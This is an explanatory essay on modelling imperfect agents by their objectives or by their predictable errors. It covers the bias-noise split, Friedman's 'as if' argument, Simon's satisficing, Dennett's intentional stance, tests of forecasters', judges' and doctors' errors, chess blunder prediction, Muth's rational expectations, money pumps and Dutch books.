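# Modelling imperfect agents by their objectives rather than their errors

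## Two ways to model an agent that makes mistakes

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often need to model how an agent makes choices, whether it is a shopper, a firm setting prices or a program playing chess. Such agents usually have a goal and usually pursue it somewhat imperfectly. One way to model them is to specify the goal and allow for random error or for the time and effort that thinking takes. The other is to describe their specific mistakes, one psychological tendency at a time. Economists have argued about which approach to use since at least the 1940s, and philosophers have faced a version of the same question when asking what it is to have beliefs and desires.

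### Objectives, departures and noise

The *objective* is what the modeller assumes the agent is trying to achieve, written as a function that ranks outcomes. The *ideal choice* is the action that best serves the objective given the agent's information, and a *departure* is any difference between that action and what the agent does. A departure is a *predictable error*, or bias, if an observer can forecast its direction from information available beforehand. *Noise* is the part of the departures that averages out and whose direction nobody can forecast. A *bounded optimiser* is an agent that does as well as it can with limited information, time or computing power, though it may still fall short of the ideal choice.

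Consider a commuter who wants short journeys. The motorway usually takes 30 minutes and the back road 32, but the motorway is slower on days with roadworks. The roads authority announces roadworks a day ahead, and the commuter hears the announcement. Occasionally, the commuter takes the back road on an ordinary day. These errors are noise, because nobody can predict which days they will fall on, and an observer's best guess each morning is still the motorway, which is the ideal choice. The commuter also takes the motorway on most roadworks days, when the back road is the ideal choice. These errors are predictable, because an observer who guessed the motorway on those days would usually be right. They count as errors because the commuter could have known about the roadworks. A commuter with no way of learning about them would be choosing well given the available information, and the delay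 would be bad luck.

When the choice is a quantity, a standard piece of statistics separates bias from noise. Let *x* be what the agent does, *b* the ideal choice and *m* the average of *x* over many occasions. Then

average of (x − b)² = (m − b)² + average of (x − m)²

The left-hand side is the mean squared error, and the right-hand side is the squared bias plus the variance. The equation follows from writing x − b as (x − m) + (m − b), squaring it and averaging. The cross term, 2(m − b)(x − m), averages to zero because x − m does.

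Suppose Ann and Bob each decide how many minutes to allow for a drive that takes 30. Over four days Ann allows 34, 24, 26 and 36, so her errors are +4, −6, −4 and +6. Bob allows 26, 24, 24 and 26, so his are −4, −6, −6 and −4. Both have a mean squared error of 26. Ann's errors average zero, so all 26 is variance. Bob's errors average −5, so 25 is squared bias and 1 is variance. Bob could cut his mean squared error from 26 to 1 by allowing five more minutes every day, but any fixed adjustment of *c* minutes would raise Ann's to 26 + c².

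The split also depends on what the observer knows, because a departure is only ever noise relative to certain information. If it rained on the two days when Ann allowed 34 and 36 minutes, an observer who notes the weather finds that she allows five minutes too many in the rain and five too few in the dry, with a variance of 1 in each case. Now 25 of her 26 points are predictable error. Four days would be far too few to establish such a pattern, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

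### Leaving the mistakes out, or putting them in

An *objective-based model* of the commuter consists of a wish for short journeys plus some noise, so the commuter sometimes picks the slower road, but less often when the difference in minutes is large. It gives the right forecast on ordinary days and the wrong one on roadworks days. An *error-based model* describes the particular mistake of taking the habitual road whatever the announcement. This corrects the forecast for roadworks days, but the modeller has to find out about the habit, and the habit is a poor guide once circumstances change. If the council opens a third road that takes 20 minutes, the objective-based model gives a forecast immediately. The error-based model implausibly predicts that the commuter will never try the new road, unless the modeller adds a rule about how habits break.

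The two approaches are less distinct than their names suggest. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, treat a person as maximising a reward minus a processing cost, and deliberately set aside the psychological causes of that cost. They use data from an earlier experiment in which groups of four played 20 rounds of a game. In each round, a player had 40 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. Each token contributed returned only 0.4 of a token to its owner, so a player interested only in tokens should have contributed nothing. Contributions did drift towards zero, but the great majority of players changed theirs by fewer than 5 tokens from one round to the next, upwards as well as downwards. Independent noise around the ideal choice would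 not produce this pattern. Evans and colleagues capture it by making large moves away from the player's prior inclination cost more than small ones. Their model therefore still consists of an objective with a cost, but the cost includes a quite specific bias.

### Friedman's "as if" argument and the reply to it

In the 1940s the economist Richard Lester asked the owners of firms how they decided on output and hiring. Their answers did not resemble the textbook calculation, in which a firm expands until marginal cost equals marginal revenue. Richard Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, gives this as background to Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on economic method, the most famous defence of leaving mistakes out of the model. Friedman argued that such interviews are the wrong test of a theory, which should be judged by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to cover. His example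 was an expert billiard player, whose shots an observer could predict very well by assuming that the player knew the relevant formulas and solved them instantly. No one believes the player does this, but a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

Friedman extended the argument to firms by appealing to selection. Firms that act as if they were maximising profit, whether from habit or by chance, prosper and grow, while those that don't tend to lose resources. The survivors will therefore look like profit-maximisers whatever their managers are thinking. Friedman accepted that theories have limits and that part of a scientist's job is to specify where they work. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather.

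Thaler replies that the billiard player is a misleading example, because economists apply their theory of saving to the typical citizen as well as to experts, and they do not adjust the assumption of optimal choice for the difficulty of the task. A bright child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model of optimal play fits that game. But even grandmasters do not play chess perfectly. Chess involves no chance, so perfect play on both sides would always lead to the same result, yet grandmasters' games end in wins for White, wins for Black and draws.

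When people make mistakes, the rational model can still predict averages if their errors cancel. According to John Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), differences between firms' forecasts have a negligible effect in aggregate as long as one firm's error is not strongly correlated with the others'. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky challenged this condition by showing that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, and therefore err in the same direction. Most people think that gun homicides outnumber gun suicides in the United States, when the suicides are about twice as common, and averaging many such answers does not cancel the error. Thaler made the same point in his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth. Economists are not troubled by an extra random term in a model, but predictable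 errors make the rational model fail in predictable ways.

This reply uses Friedman's own standard, since it concerns predictions rather than the realism of assumptions. It does not undermine the "as if" argument where errors are mostly noise, or where selection is strong enough to remove those who make them. Muth pointed to one such pressure, which is that an insider who forecasts better than the firms do can profit from it.

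The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), objects to the rule about evidence itself. He argues that even if a good used car is one that drives well, a road test is not the only useful check. Looking under the hood helps a buyer judge how the car will run on roads not yet tried. In a passage quoted in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), Hausman adds that inspecting a theory's assumptions matters most when someone extends the theory to new circumstances or revises it after a failed prediction.

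Marcos Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* discusses a case from Friedman's own later work, on the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The relation had predicted well, and policymakers hoped to use it by accepting more inflation in return for more jobs. In 1968 Friedman argued that the gain in jobs would not last. Workers supply more labour at first because they judge their wages by the old prices. Once they notice that prices have risen, they demand higher pay, and unemployment returns to its former level. This argument depends on what workers believe, which the statistical relation left out. Picchio is right that this breaks Friedman's rule, but it does not count against modelling people by their objectives, because Friedman got the better forecast by asking what workers wanted and what they knew.

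### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) raised a more basic difficulty. The classical theory requires an agent to assign a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently and, in most versions, know the probabilities. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity. From a chess position in the middle of a game, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ sequences. Simon tried a simpler procedure on two such positions, looking for a good move rather than the best one. He looked for a line that led to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped the line if one of them refuted it. That left fewer than 100 sequences to examine.

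Simon's house seller likewise sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises that price if satisfactory offers come easily and lowers it if they are scarce. Economists call this *satisficing*.

A satisficer is not necessarily a bounded optimiser. Satisficing could be treated as optimisation if the agent took search costs into account and stopped when further search was no longer worthwhile, but Simon anticipated this argument and replied that the agent does not, in general, know those costs. To compute the best acceptance price for each day, the seller would need virtually complete information about the probabilities of all future offers, far more than it takes to compare one offer with a fixed price. Simon added that people's shortcuts may not be the best available even at the level of complexity they can manage.

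Muth drew the opposite conclusion from the same debate, that economists' models of change over time assumed too little rationality. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Simon's argument is a strong objection to treating the optimising model as a description of how people think, but Muth expressly rejected that reading. It remains unclear whether satisficers' choices differ from the ideal in a predictable direction. For example, a seller's errors are predictable if their standard is too low on every sale, but are only noise if it varies around the right level.

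### Predicting from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned prediction from goals into a general account of having a mind. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone taking the *physical stance* traces the computer's circuits using the laws of physics, while someone taking the *design stance* follows its program, trusting the parts to work as intended. By 1971 the best programs were already too complex for either method to be practical. An opponent did better to adopt the *intentional stance*, which means ascribing a goal and some information to the machine, working out the best move, and expecting the machine to make it. The choice of stance depends on the job. In Dennett's account, the machine's opponent uses the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance, and its repairman the physical stance.

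Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes the general method. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as the evidence requires. The earlier paper describes how people revise in practice. When a prediction fails, they first suppose that the agent lacked some information, or they adjust its goals, and only later do they doubt its rationality. Someone who saw the commuter on the motorway during roadworks would guess that the commuter had missed the announcement or liked the motorway for some other reason. This habit is often sound, but it can lead people to overlook a real mistake.

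Dennett acknowledges that we cannot predict lapses or design flaws from the intentional stance, because anyone taking it assumes there are none. Predictions are also less accurate if the predictor is worse than the machine at finding the best move. Dennett observes that when a person becomes too unpredictable to treat as rational, others switch to a kind of design stance and work from known patterns of response, which is in effect an error-based model.

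### What the model is for

People who model the commuter need different things from the model, much as Dennett's opponent and repairman need different things from the same machine. A traffic planner predicting how full the motorway will be during next week's roadworks needs to know about the habit but can ignore the reason for it. An official deciding whether a larger warning sign would help the commuter must judge what serves the commuter's interests, and so needs to separate the objective from the mistakes. If the official used a model that fit the choices perfectly by assuming the commuter loves motorways, they would leave the sign alone. The designer of a navigation app needs the objective to recommend a road, and some idea of whether the commuter will follow the advice. The designer must also expect the old pattern to shift once the app is in use, much as the Phillips curve did when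 governments tried to exploit it.

Thaler objects that economics uses the theory of optimal choice both to define the best choice and to predict what people actually choose. He would keep that theory for defining the best choice and add descriptive theories for prediction, with Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of risky choice as the leading example. Whether adding descriptive theories is worthwhile depends on what the model is for and on how much of the agent's error is predictable.

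A modeller therefore first tests whether the departures can be forecast. If they can, the next question is whether someone could profit from forecasting them, and whether that would make them disappear. The modeller then represents the remaining departures as noise in the choice or as the effort of gathering information and thinking, and compares the result with a psychological model of the same behaviour. The last two steps are to distinguish mistakes from unusual preferences and then to infer the objective from behaviour.

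## Testing whether the errors can be predicted

To test whether an agent's errors are predictable, an analyst first specifies the agent's objective and the information it had when choosing. The analyst then computes the error on each occasion and checks whether anything in that information predicts it. Economists have mostly run this test on forecasts, where the error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Judges and doctors are harder to test, because their decisions often prevent the analyst from seeing the outcome that would show whether they were right. Chess endgames are the easiest case, since a computer can look up the best move.

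### The condition and a small regression

Let the error *e* be the outcome minus the forecast. If a forecaster wants the smallest possible mean squared error, the ideal forecast is the average outcome given the available information, and so

E[e | information] = 0

Here E stands for the average and the bar means "given". The errors must average zero overall and on any set of occasions the forecaster could have recognised in advance. Otherwise a fixed adjustment on those occasions would improve the forecasts, as five extra minutes would have helped Bob. Muth's rational expectations impose this condition on firms. To test it, the analyst picks a variable *z* that the agent knew and fits the line e = a + bz. Both *a* and *b* should be zero, apart from sampling error.

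Suppose an ice-cream seller stocks up each morning after hearing the temperature forecast. On four days the forecast is 4 degrees below normal, 2 below, 2 above and 4 above. Demand minus stock comes to −10, −10, +10 and +10 tubs. The average error is zero, so the seller looks unbiased until the analyst compares the errors with the temperatures. Since both series average zero, the slope is the sum of their products divided by the sum of the squared temperatures:

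b = (40 + 20 + 20 + 40) / (16 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 3

Stocking three more tubs for each degree above normal, and three fewer for each degree below, would have left errors of +2, −4, +4 and −2. The mean squared error would have fallen from 100 to 10.

This verdict depends on what the analyst assumed. If the seller had not heard the temperature forecast, the pattern would reflect missing information. If unsold tubs melt, and a melted tub costs more than a lost sale, the seller earns more by deliberately stocking less than average demand, which makes the average error positive.

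Luck complicates the test when the outcome is yes or no. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) compares people's stated chances of finding work within three months with whether they found it. Someone who puts the chance at 80% and stays unemployed may have judged it correctly and been unlucky. Averaging over people who are similar enough removes the luck and leaves the gap between their beliefs and their real chances.

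### Why the average forecast underreacts

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko 2010, final version 2015) uses an especially informative *z*, the forecast revision, which is the change since the previous survey in the forecast for the same future period. If forecasters raise their forecasts and the outcome still tends to be higher, they have not raised them enough. A positive slope therefore indicates underreaction to news, and a negative slope indicates overreaction.

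Their main data came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of American forecasters. For average inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, the slope was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by 1.23 points.

This could happen without anyone misusing the information they have. Suppose that each quarter a share *s* of forecasters miss the latest news, while the rest take it in fully. Then

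new average = (1 − s) × fully informed forecast + s × old average

and rearranging gives

fully informed forecast − new average = [s / (1 − s)] × (new average − old average)

If the old forecast was 2% and the news justifies 4%, the average moves to 3% when half the forecasters update. That is a revision of one point, and the expected remaining error is also one point. A slope of 1.23 implies that *s* is about 0.55, which means forecasters update every six to seven months on average. Coibion and Gorodnichenko derive the same regression from a second model, in which every forecaster follows the news but observes it with private noise, and so sensibly gives it only partial weight.

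In both models, an observer can predict the error of the average forecast, but individual forecasters cannot correct it because they do not see the average when they submit their own forecasts. The regression therefore rejects the idea that everyone is both fully informed and rational, without showing which part is false.

### Why individual forecasters overreact

Individual forecasters know their own revisions, so a rational forecaster's revisions should not predict that forecaster's errors, however poor their information. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions for 22 series from two surveys, using both average and individual forecasts. For the average forecast, the slope was positive in 17 series, and significantly so in 9 at the 5% level. When they pooled individual forecasts, it was negative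 in 14 series, 8 of them significantly. The exceptions included unemployment and short-term interest rates, where individuals underreacted.

A small model shows how both results can hold at once. Everyone starts with a forecast of zero, and each person sees the coming change *x* plus some private noise. The best weight to put on this signal is *G*, the share of its variance that comes from *x*, but people use a weight *w* instead. Averaging over many people removes the noise, so the average forecast moves by *wx* and falls short by (1 − w)x. The two slopes are

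average forecast: (1 − w)/w  individual forecasts: (G − w)/w

If *G* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.6, the slope is +0.67 for the average and −0.33 for individuals. Each person reacts too strongly to their own signal but doesn't react to anyone else's, so the average moves too little. These weights make people react 50% more than they should, which is roughly what Bordalo and colleagues estimate.

Pure noise can also look like overreaction in this regression. Someone who types 3 when they mean 2 raises the revision by one and lowers the error by one, which pushes the slope down. To address this, Bordalo and colleagues compared errors at one forecast horizon with revisions at another and still found strong overreaction.

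More recent work has tried to establish which news people misuse. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, measured the public news each forecaster received by comparing the latest official figures, which the survey form shows, with that person's earlier forecasts. Forecasters stuck too closely to their earlier views, overreacted to the part of their revisions that public news did not explain, and, for most variables, underreacted to the public news. Overconfidence in private information could account for all three patterns. In the estimated models, forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five.

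Other explanations do not require a psychological bias. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) models forecasters who see a series contaminated by persistent noise and deliberately shrink their estimates, accepting some bias to reduce their mean squared error. This shrinkage, which statisticians call regularisation, can produce slopes that look like underreaction or overreaction.

Forecasters may also want something besides accuracy. Coibion and Gorodnichenko consider one who also wants to tell clients a consistent story, and so minimises the expected squared error plus α times the squared revision. Setting the derivative to zero gives

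expected error = α × revision

An analyst who assumed that the forecaster wanted only accuracy would mistake this reluctance to revise a forecast for slowness to take in news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko find similar patterns in consumers' expectations and in expectations drawn from financial markets, so reputation probably does not explain the whole result.

### Hindsight and the search for predictors

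All these regressions share a weakness, which is that the analyst estimates the slope from the whole history, including years that the forecasters had not yet seen. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, set a harder test. At each date they estimated the slope using only the data available by then, used it to correct the next forecast, and checked whether the correction helped. For average forecasts three quarters ahead, correcting for revisions had these effects:

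| Forecast variable | Change in total squared error |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 25.1% larger |
| Real GDP growth | 11.9% larger |
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | 2.3% larger |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | 1.5% smaller |
| Housing starts | 4.7% smaller |
| Federal funds rate | 20.3% smaller |

The pandemic shows how correcting forecasts can make them worse. Forecasters cut their growth forecasts in 2020, and the regression lowered them further because it had been estimated on data in which forecasters underreacted. The economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied.

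Interest rates were the main exception. Yields fell for decades while forecasters kept predicting higher yields than occurred, so correcting for the average past error reduced the total squared error for the ten-year yield by 29.5%. This bias may not be irrational. Eva and Winkler point out that it could reflect firm prior beliefs about where rates settle in the long run, which even a careful learner would take a long time to abandon.

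The original inflation result also depends heavily on the period. In work described in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Roman Frydman and a co-author found a slope of 1.117 for the 1970s but only 0.072 for 1980 to 2019, with a standard error of 0.139. When they let the data determine the breaks between periods, the slope was significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974. A forecaster in 1985 would therefore have gained little by correcting for the pattern of the 1970s, even though an analyst in 2010 could see a regular pattern in the full record.

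Errors can be predictable even when a test fails to predict them, because two biases can cancel out. Taipliadis (2025), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, studied equity analysts' forecasts of company revenues. The analysts' overall revisions predicted errors poorly on new data, but Taipliadis could predict the errors after splitting the revisions into responses to public news, responses to private news and corrections of earlier forecasts. When news justified a 1% rise in expected revenue, analysts raised their forecasts by 0.03 percentage points too little if the news was public and 0.08 too much if it was private. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) documents delayed overreaction, in which expectations overshoot only some time after a shock. A single regression slope then mixes different stages of the response, which can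 also make predictable errors harder to detect.

An analyst who tries enough variables will also find one that seems to predict the errors. If 20 predictors are useless and unrelated to one another, and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Coibion and Gorodnichenko chose four variables that earlier research had already linked to inflation forecast errors, and all four predicted them. Once they accounted for revisions, only unemployment still did, which they say could be a statistical accident. They had a theoretical reason to test revisions, and the theory predicted the sign in advance, which gives some protection against a chance finding.

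The better protection is to choose the predictors on one set of data and test them on another. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* does this. Its algorithm learned from earlier survey waves, whose outcomes were already known, and then predicted the errors of people surveyed in October 2023, before anyone knew whether they would find work.

### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), trained an algorithm to predict that risk from case records. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear.

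That does not yet prove that the judges made predictable errors. They may have cared about other things, such as a defendant's age, or noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. The data also don't show what detained defendants would have done, because only released defendants can miss a court date.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for all three problems. Suppose a judge releases defendants whose risk of failing to appear is below some threshold *t*, which depends on how bad the judge thinks it is to detain someone needlessly. Given everything the judge knows, including what the judge saw in court, everyone released has a risk of at most *t* and everyone detained has a risk of at least *t*. The same must then be true of the averages. For any two groups of defendants to whom the judge applies the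 same threshold,

failure rate of those released in one group ≤ t ≤ failure rate of those detained in the other

The analyst does not need to know *t* or what the judge saw. If the released defendants in one group fail to appear more often than the detained defendants in another would have, no threshold or private information can justify both decisions. Rambachan calls this a misranking.

The failure rate of detained defendants is still missing, but the near-random assignment of cases to judges limits what it could be. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 100 comparable defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 fail to appear, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 do. At worst, all 10 people the lenient judge detained would also have failed to appear, making 30 in total. So at most 18 of the strict judge's 40 detainees, or 45%, would have failed to appear.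 If the strict judge releases people from another group who fail to appear 50% of the time, the judge has misranked them relative to these detainees.

The groups must share a threshold, so the analyst has to make an assumption about the judge's aims. Rambachan assumes that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. Without an assumption of this kind, any pattern of decisions could pass the test, because the judge's threshold could vary with every detail of a case.

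Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, who together handled 243,118 cases. The researchers trained a model on defendants released by the other judges, used it to sort cases into ten levels of predicted risk, and looked for misrankings across the levels. At least 20% of the 25 judges made systematic mistakes. They underreacted to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

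The result held when the researchers let the threshold vary with the defendant's race, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. It could still be wrong if judges had other aims that the records do not capture. For example, judges might prefer to release married defendants for the sake of their families. If those defendants were also more likely to miss court, this preference could look like a prediction error.

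The earlier comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions. Rambachan argues that reading it as evidence of mistakes requires assuming that all judges have the same aims and private information, and that those aims do not vary with the defendant's characteristics. Testing judges one at a time avoids these assumptions. It also shows that the mistakes occur at the extremes of predicted risk. For the judges who made systematic mistakes, letting an algorithm decide only those cases did at least as well as the judges. Letting it decide every case could reduce worst-case social welfare, a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, by up to 25% under some weightings. Finding predictable errors in some of a judge's decisions therefore does not justify overriding all of them.

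### Doctors who test too much and too little

Incentives can also produce decisions that look like mistakes. A doctor who orders too many tests may be earning money from them or guarding against lawsuits, and one who orders too few may be under pressure to save money. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) used an algorithm to estimate emergency patients' risk of heart attack and compared the estimates with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low but did not test others whose risk was predictably high. A general incentive to test more, or to test less, cannot easily explain both errors.

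The doctors might still have had information that the algorithm lacked. Perhaps the untested patients looked healthier in person than on paper. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a natural experiment, in which some shifts tested more patients than others, largely regardless of who came in. It confirmed both errors. They also offer some evidence that doctors made these errors because they used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to symptoms that people associate with heart attacks, such as chest pain.

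### Chess, where the best move is on record

Chess positions with only a few pieces left avoid most of these difficulties. The players want to win, both can see the whole board, and computers have worked out the result of every possible move. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used such positions from millions of recorded games to try to predict blunders, which are moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders far better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock.

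A simple measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders. An observer can use it to forecast how often players go wrong, but this does not by itself show that the players are biased, since someone who moved at random would also blunder most often where most moves are blunders. Anderson and colleagues also found positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which is harder to attribute to noise if skill is supposed to reduce noise.

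To forecast the direction of a chess player's error, a model has to predict which wrong move the player will choose. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of neural networks trained on online games to predict the move a person would make rather than the best one. Each network learned from players at a particular level and matched roughly half of their moves, more than conventional chess engines did. Another network predicted whether the player was about to make a large mistake. Maia-2 (2024) replaced the networks for each level with a single model that takes the players' skill into account, and Maia4All (2025) adapts to an individual from as few as 20 games.

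Maia can match more human moves than an engine does without predicting more errors. Many of the moves it predicts correctly are good ones, and some of its advantage may come from predicting which of several equally good moves people prefer. The relevant test is whether, in positions where players go wrong, the model predicts the particular bad move they choose more often than a model of value plus noise would.

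## Why a predictable error can be exploited

A chess player who knows which blunders an opponent tends to make can steer the game towards positions where those blunders are likely. An error is *exploitable* if someone who foresees it can gain at the agent's expense. Economists and philosophers have offered several reasons to expect few such errors from capable agents. Muth's argument starts from the profit an outsider could make. Money-pump and Dutch-book arguments start from the loss an inconsistent agent would suffer, and a more recent argument about AI starts from the agent's ability to find the error without help. Because the premises differ, one argument may apply to an error that another does not cover.

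### Profit from a better forecast

Muth considered a market for a good that nobody can store, in which firms decide how much to produce before they know the price. He measured every quantity and price as a deviation from its normal level:

demand: C = −βp
supply: P = γpᵉ + u
market clearing: P = C

Here *C* is the amount consumed, *P* the amount produced, *p* the price, *pᵉ* the price firms expected when they started production, and *u* a shock such as the weather. The positive numbers β and γ measure how strongly buyers respond to the price and firms to the price they expect. Setting supply equal to demand gives

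p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β

If nobody can foresee the weather, the best forecast of *u* is zero and the best forecast of the price is −(γ/β)pᵉ. So when firms expect a price above normal, an economist who knows the model should expect a price below normal.

Suppose 1,000 identical firms each produce one more tonne for every extra £1 they expect on the price, and buyers take 2,000 more tonnes for every £1 the price falls. If the firms expect a price £10 above normal, they produce 10,000 extra tonnes, and the price has to fall to £5 below normal for buyers to take them, so the forecast was £15 too high. At the actual price, each firm would have done best to produce 5 tonnes less than normal, but it produced 10 more. The first of those 15 surplus tonnes cost barely more than it sold for and the last cost £15 more, so each firm makes about £112.50 (½ × 15 × £15) less than it would have at its best output.

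Someone with the better forecast could avoid that loss by running one of the firms, or could sell the forecast to the others. Muth mentions both options, along with speculating in stocks of goods that can be stored. As more firms acted on the forecast, output would drop and the price would recover. The opportunity disappears only when the firms' expectation matches the model's prediction, which requires pᵉ = −(γ/β)pᵉ and therefore pᵉ = 0. Firms then expect the normal price, and the actual price differs from it only because of the weather.

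When part of the shock is foreseeable, the same steps give

pᵉ = −E[u] / (β + γ)

If everyone expects good weather to add 6,000 tonnes, firms should expect a price £2 below normal. The firms then cut production by 2,000 tonnes, and buyers take the remaining 4,000 at that price. A forecaster who forgot that firms would react would predict a fall of £3. This is why Muth insisted that expectations depend on the structure of the whole market.

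The argument applies to errors that firms share. If each of the 1,000 firms missed by around £10 in unrelated directions, their average forecast would typically miss by only about 30p, which is why Muth thought such errors hardly mattered in aggregate. Each firm would still lose money on its own mistake, and Muth accepted that a single firm's expectations could be less accurate than the theory's. A market price can therefore be free of predictable error even if most firms' forecasts are not.

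Even a shared bias can be harmless. Muth allowed firms to give the latest news too much or too little weight, and found that this did not affect prices if each period's shock was unrelated to the next. It had a large effect if the shocks were permanent, such as a change in technology.

For an insider to remove the firms' shared error by trading for profit, the insider must be able to forecast better than the firms, trade on that forecast, and trade enough to move the price. Real markets do not always meet these conditions. When Muth adds storage to his model, his speculators are cautious. They hold stocks in proportion to the price rise they expect, and hold less when the price is more uncertain.

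### The money pump

Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money even without a market. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a new professor can choose between a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. When the difference in pay is small, the professor cares more about prestige, and so prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But the professor also prefers assistant to full because the pay is much better.

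Suppose the professor holds the full professorship and the dean charges $1 for each change of contract. The professor pays to move from full to assistant, then from assistant to associate, then from associate back to full. The professor prefers each new contract to the one before it, but ends up with the original contract and $3 less. The dean can then start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

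An obvious reply is that a professor who knew all three offers in advance could avoid the money pump by working backwards from the last one. Once in the associate post, they would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the associate post means ending up where they started, $3 poorer. Refusing it means keeping the assistant post, having paid only $1. The professor prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, so they make the first trade and refuse the second.

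Gustafsson answers with a different sequence of offers. The professor again holds the full professorship, and accepting any offer ends the meeting:

1. The dean offers to end the meeting for $1, leaving the professor with the full professorship.
2. If the professor refuses, the dean offers the associate post in exchange, at no charge.
3. If the professor refuses that too, the dean offers the assistant post in exchange, at no charge.

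The professor works backwards again. They would accept the assistant post if the meeting got that far, so when the dean offers the associate post, they are choosing between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. The choice at the start is therefore between paying $1 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor. If the professor values the difference at more than $1, they pay, even though they could have stayed a full professor for nothing by refusing every offer. They pay because they look ahead. Someone who judged each offer separately would have refused to pay, turned down the associate post and taken the assistant post for free.

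To refuse to trade, the professor would have to turn down the assistant post at the end despite preferring it. Gustafsson rejects the idea that people can escape exploitation by sticking resolutely to a plan. He also considers a professor who especially dislikes paying for something they could have had for nothing, and so counts getting it that way as a different, worse outcome. He replies that if we may split outcomes as finely as we like, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. The same freedom would make a model useless for prediction, because the modeller could explain any choice afterwards by redescribing what the agent got.

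The argument also requires that someone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a little for it, and that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force such a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely. That is a reasonable assumption in a theory of rationality, but it makes the argument less useful for prediction, because a professor with an honest dean could keep these preferences for a whole career at no cost.

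Philosophers have extended money pumps to preferences that look sensible. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, imagine drawing a ball from each urn and telling such a person only whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on a given colour pays the same from either urn. If they differ, red from the known urn means black from the unknown one, so anyone who then preferred the known urn for red would have to prefer the unknown urn for black. For at least one colour, the person prefers the known urn now but can foresee losing that preference whatever they learn. Elga and Gustafsson argue that such a person will, in some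 sequences of choices, give up something they could have kept and gain nothing in return.

### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. It exploits inconsistent beliefs, as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it will stay dry. The gambler will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells the gambler both tickets for £1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the gambler loses 20p whatever the weather. If the gambler put the two chances at 40% each, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the gambler for 80p and collect £1. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit this way if the two chances add up to 100%.

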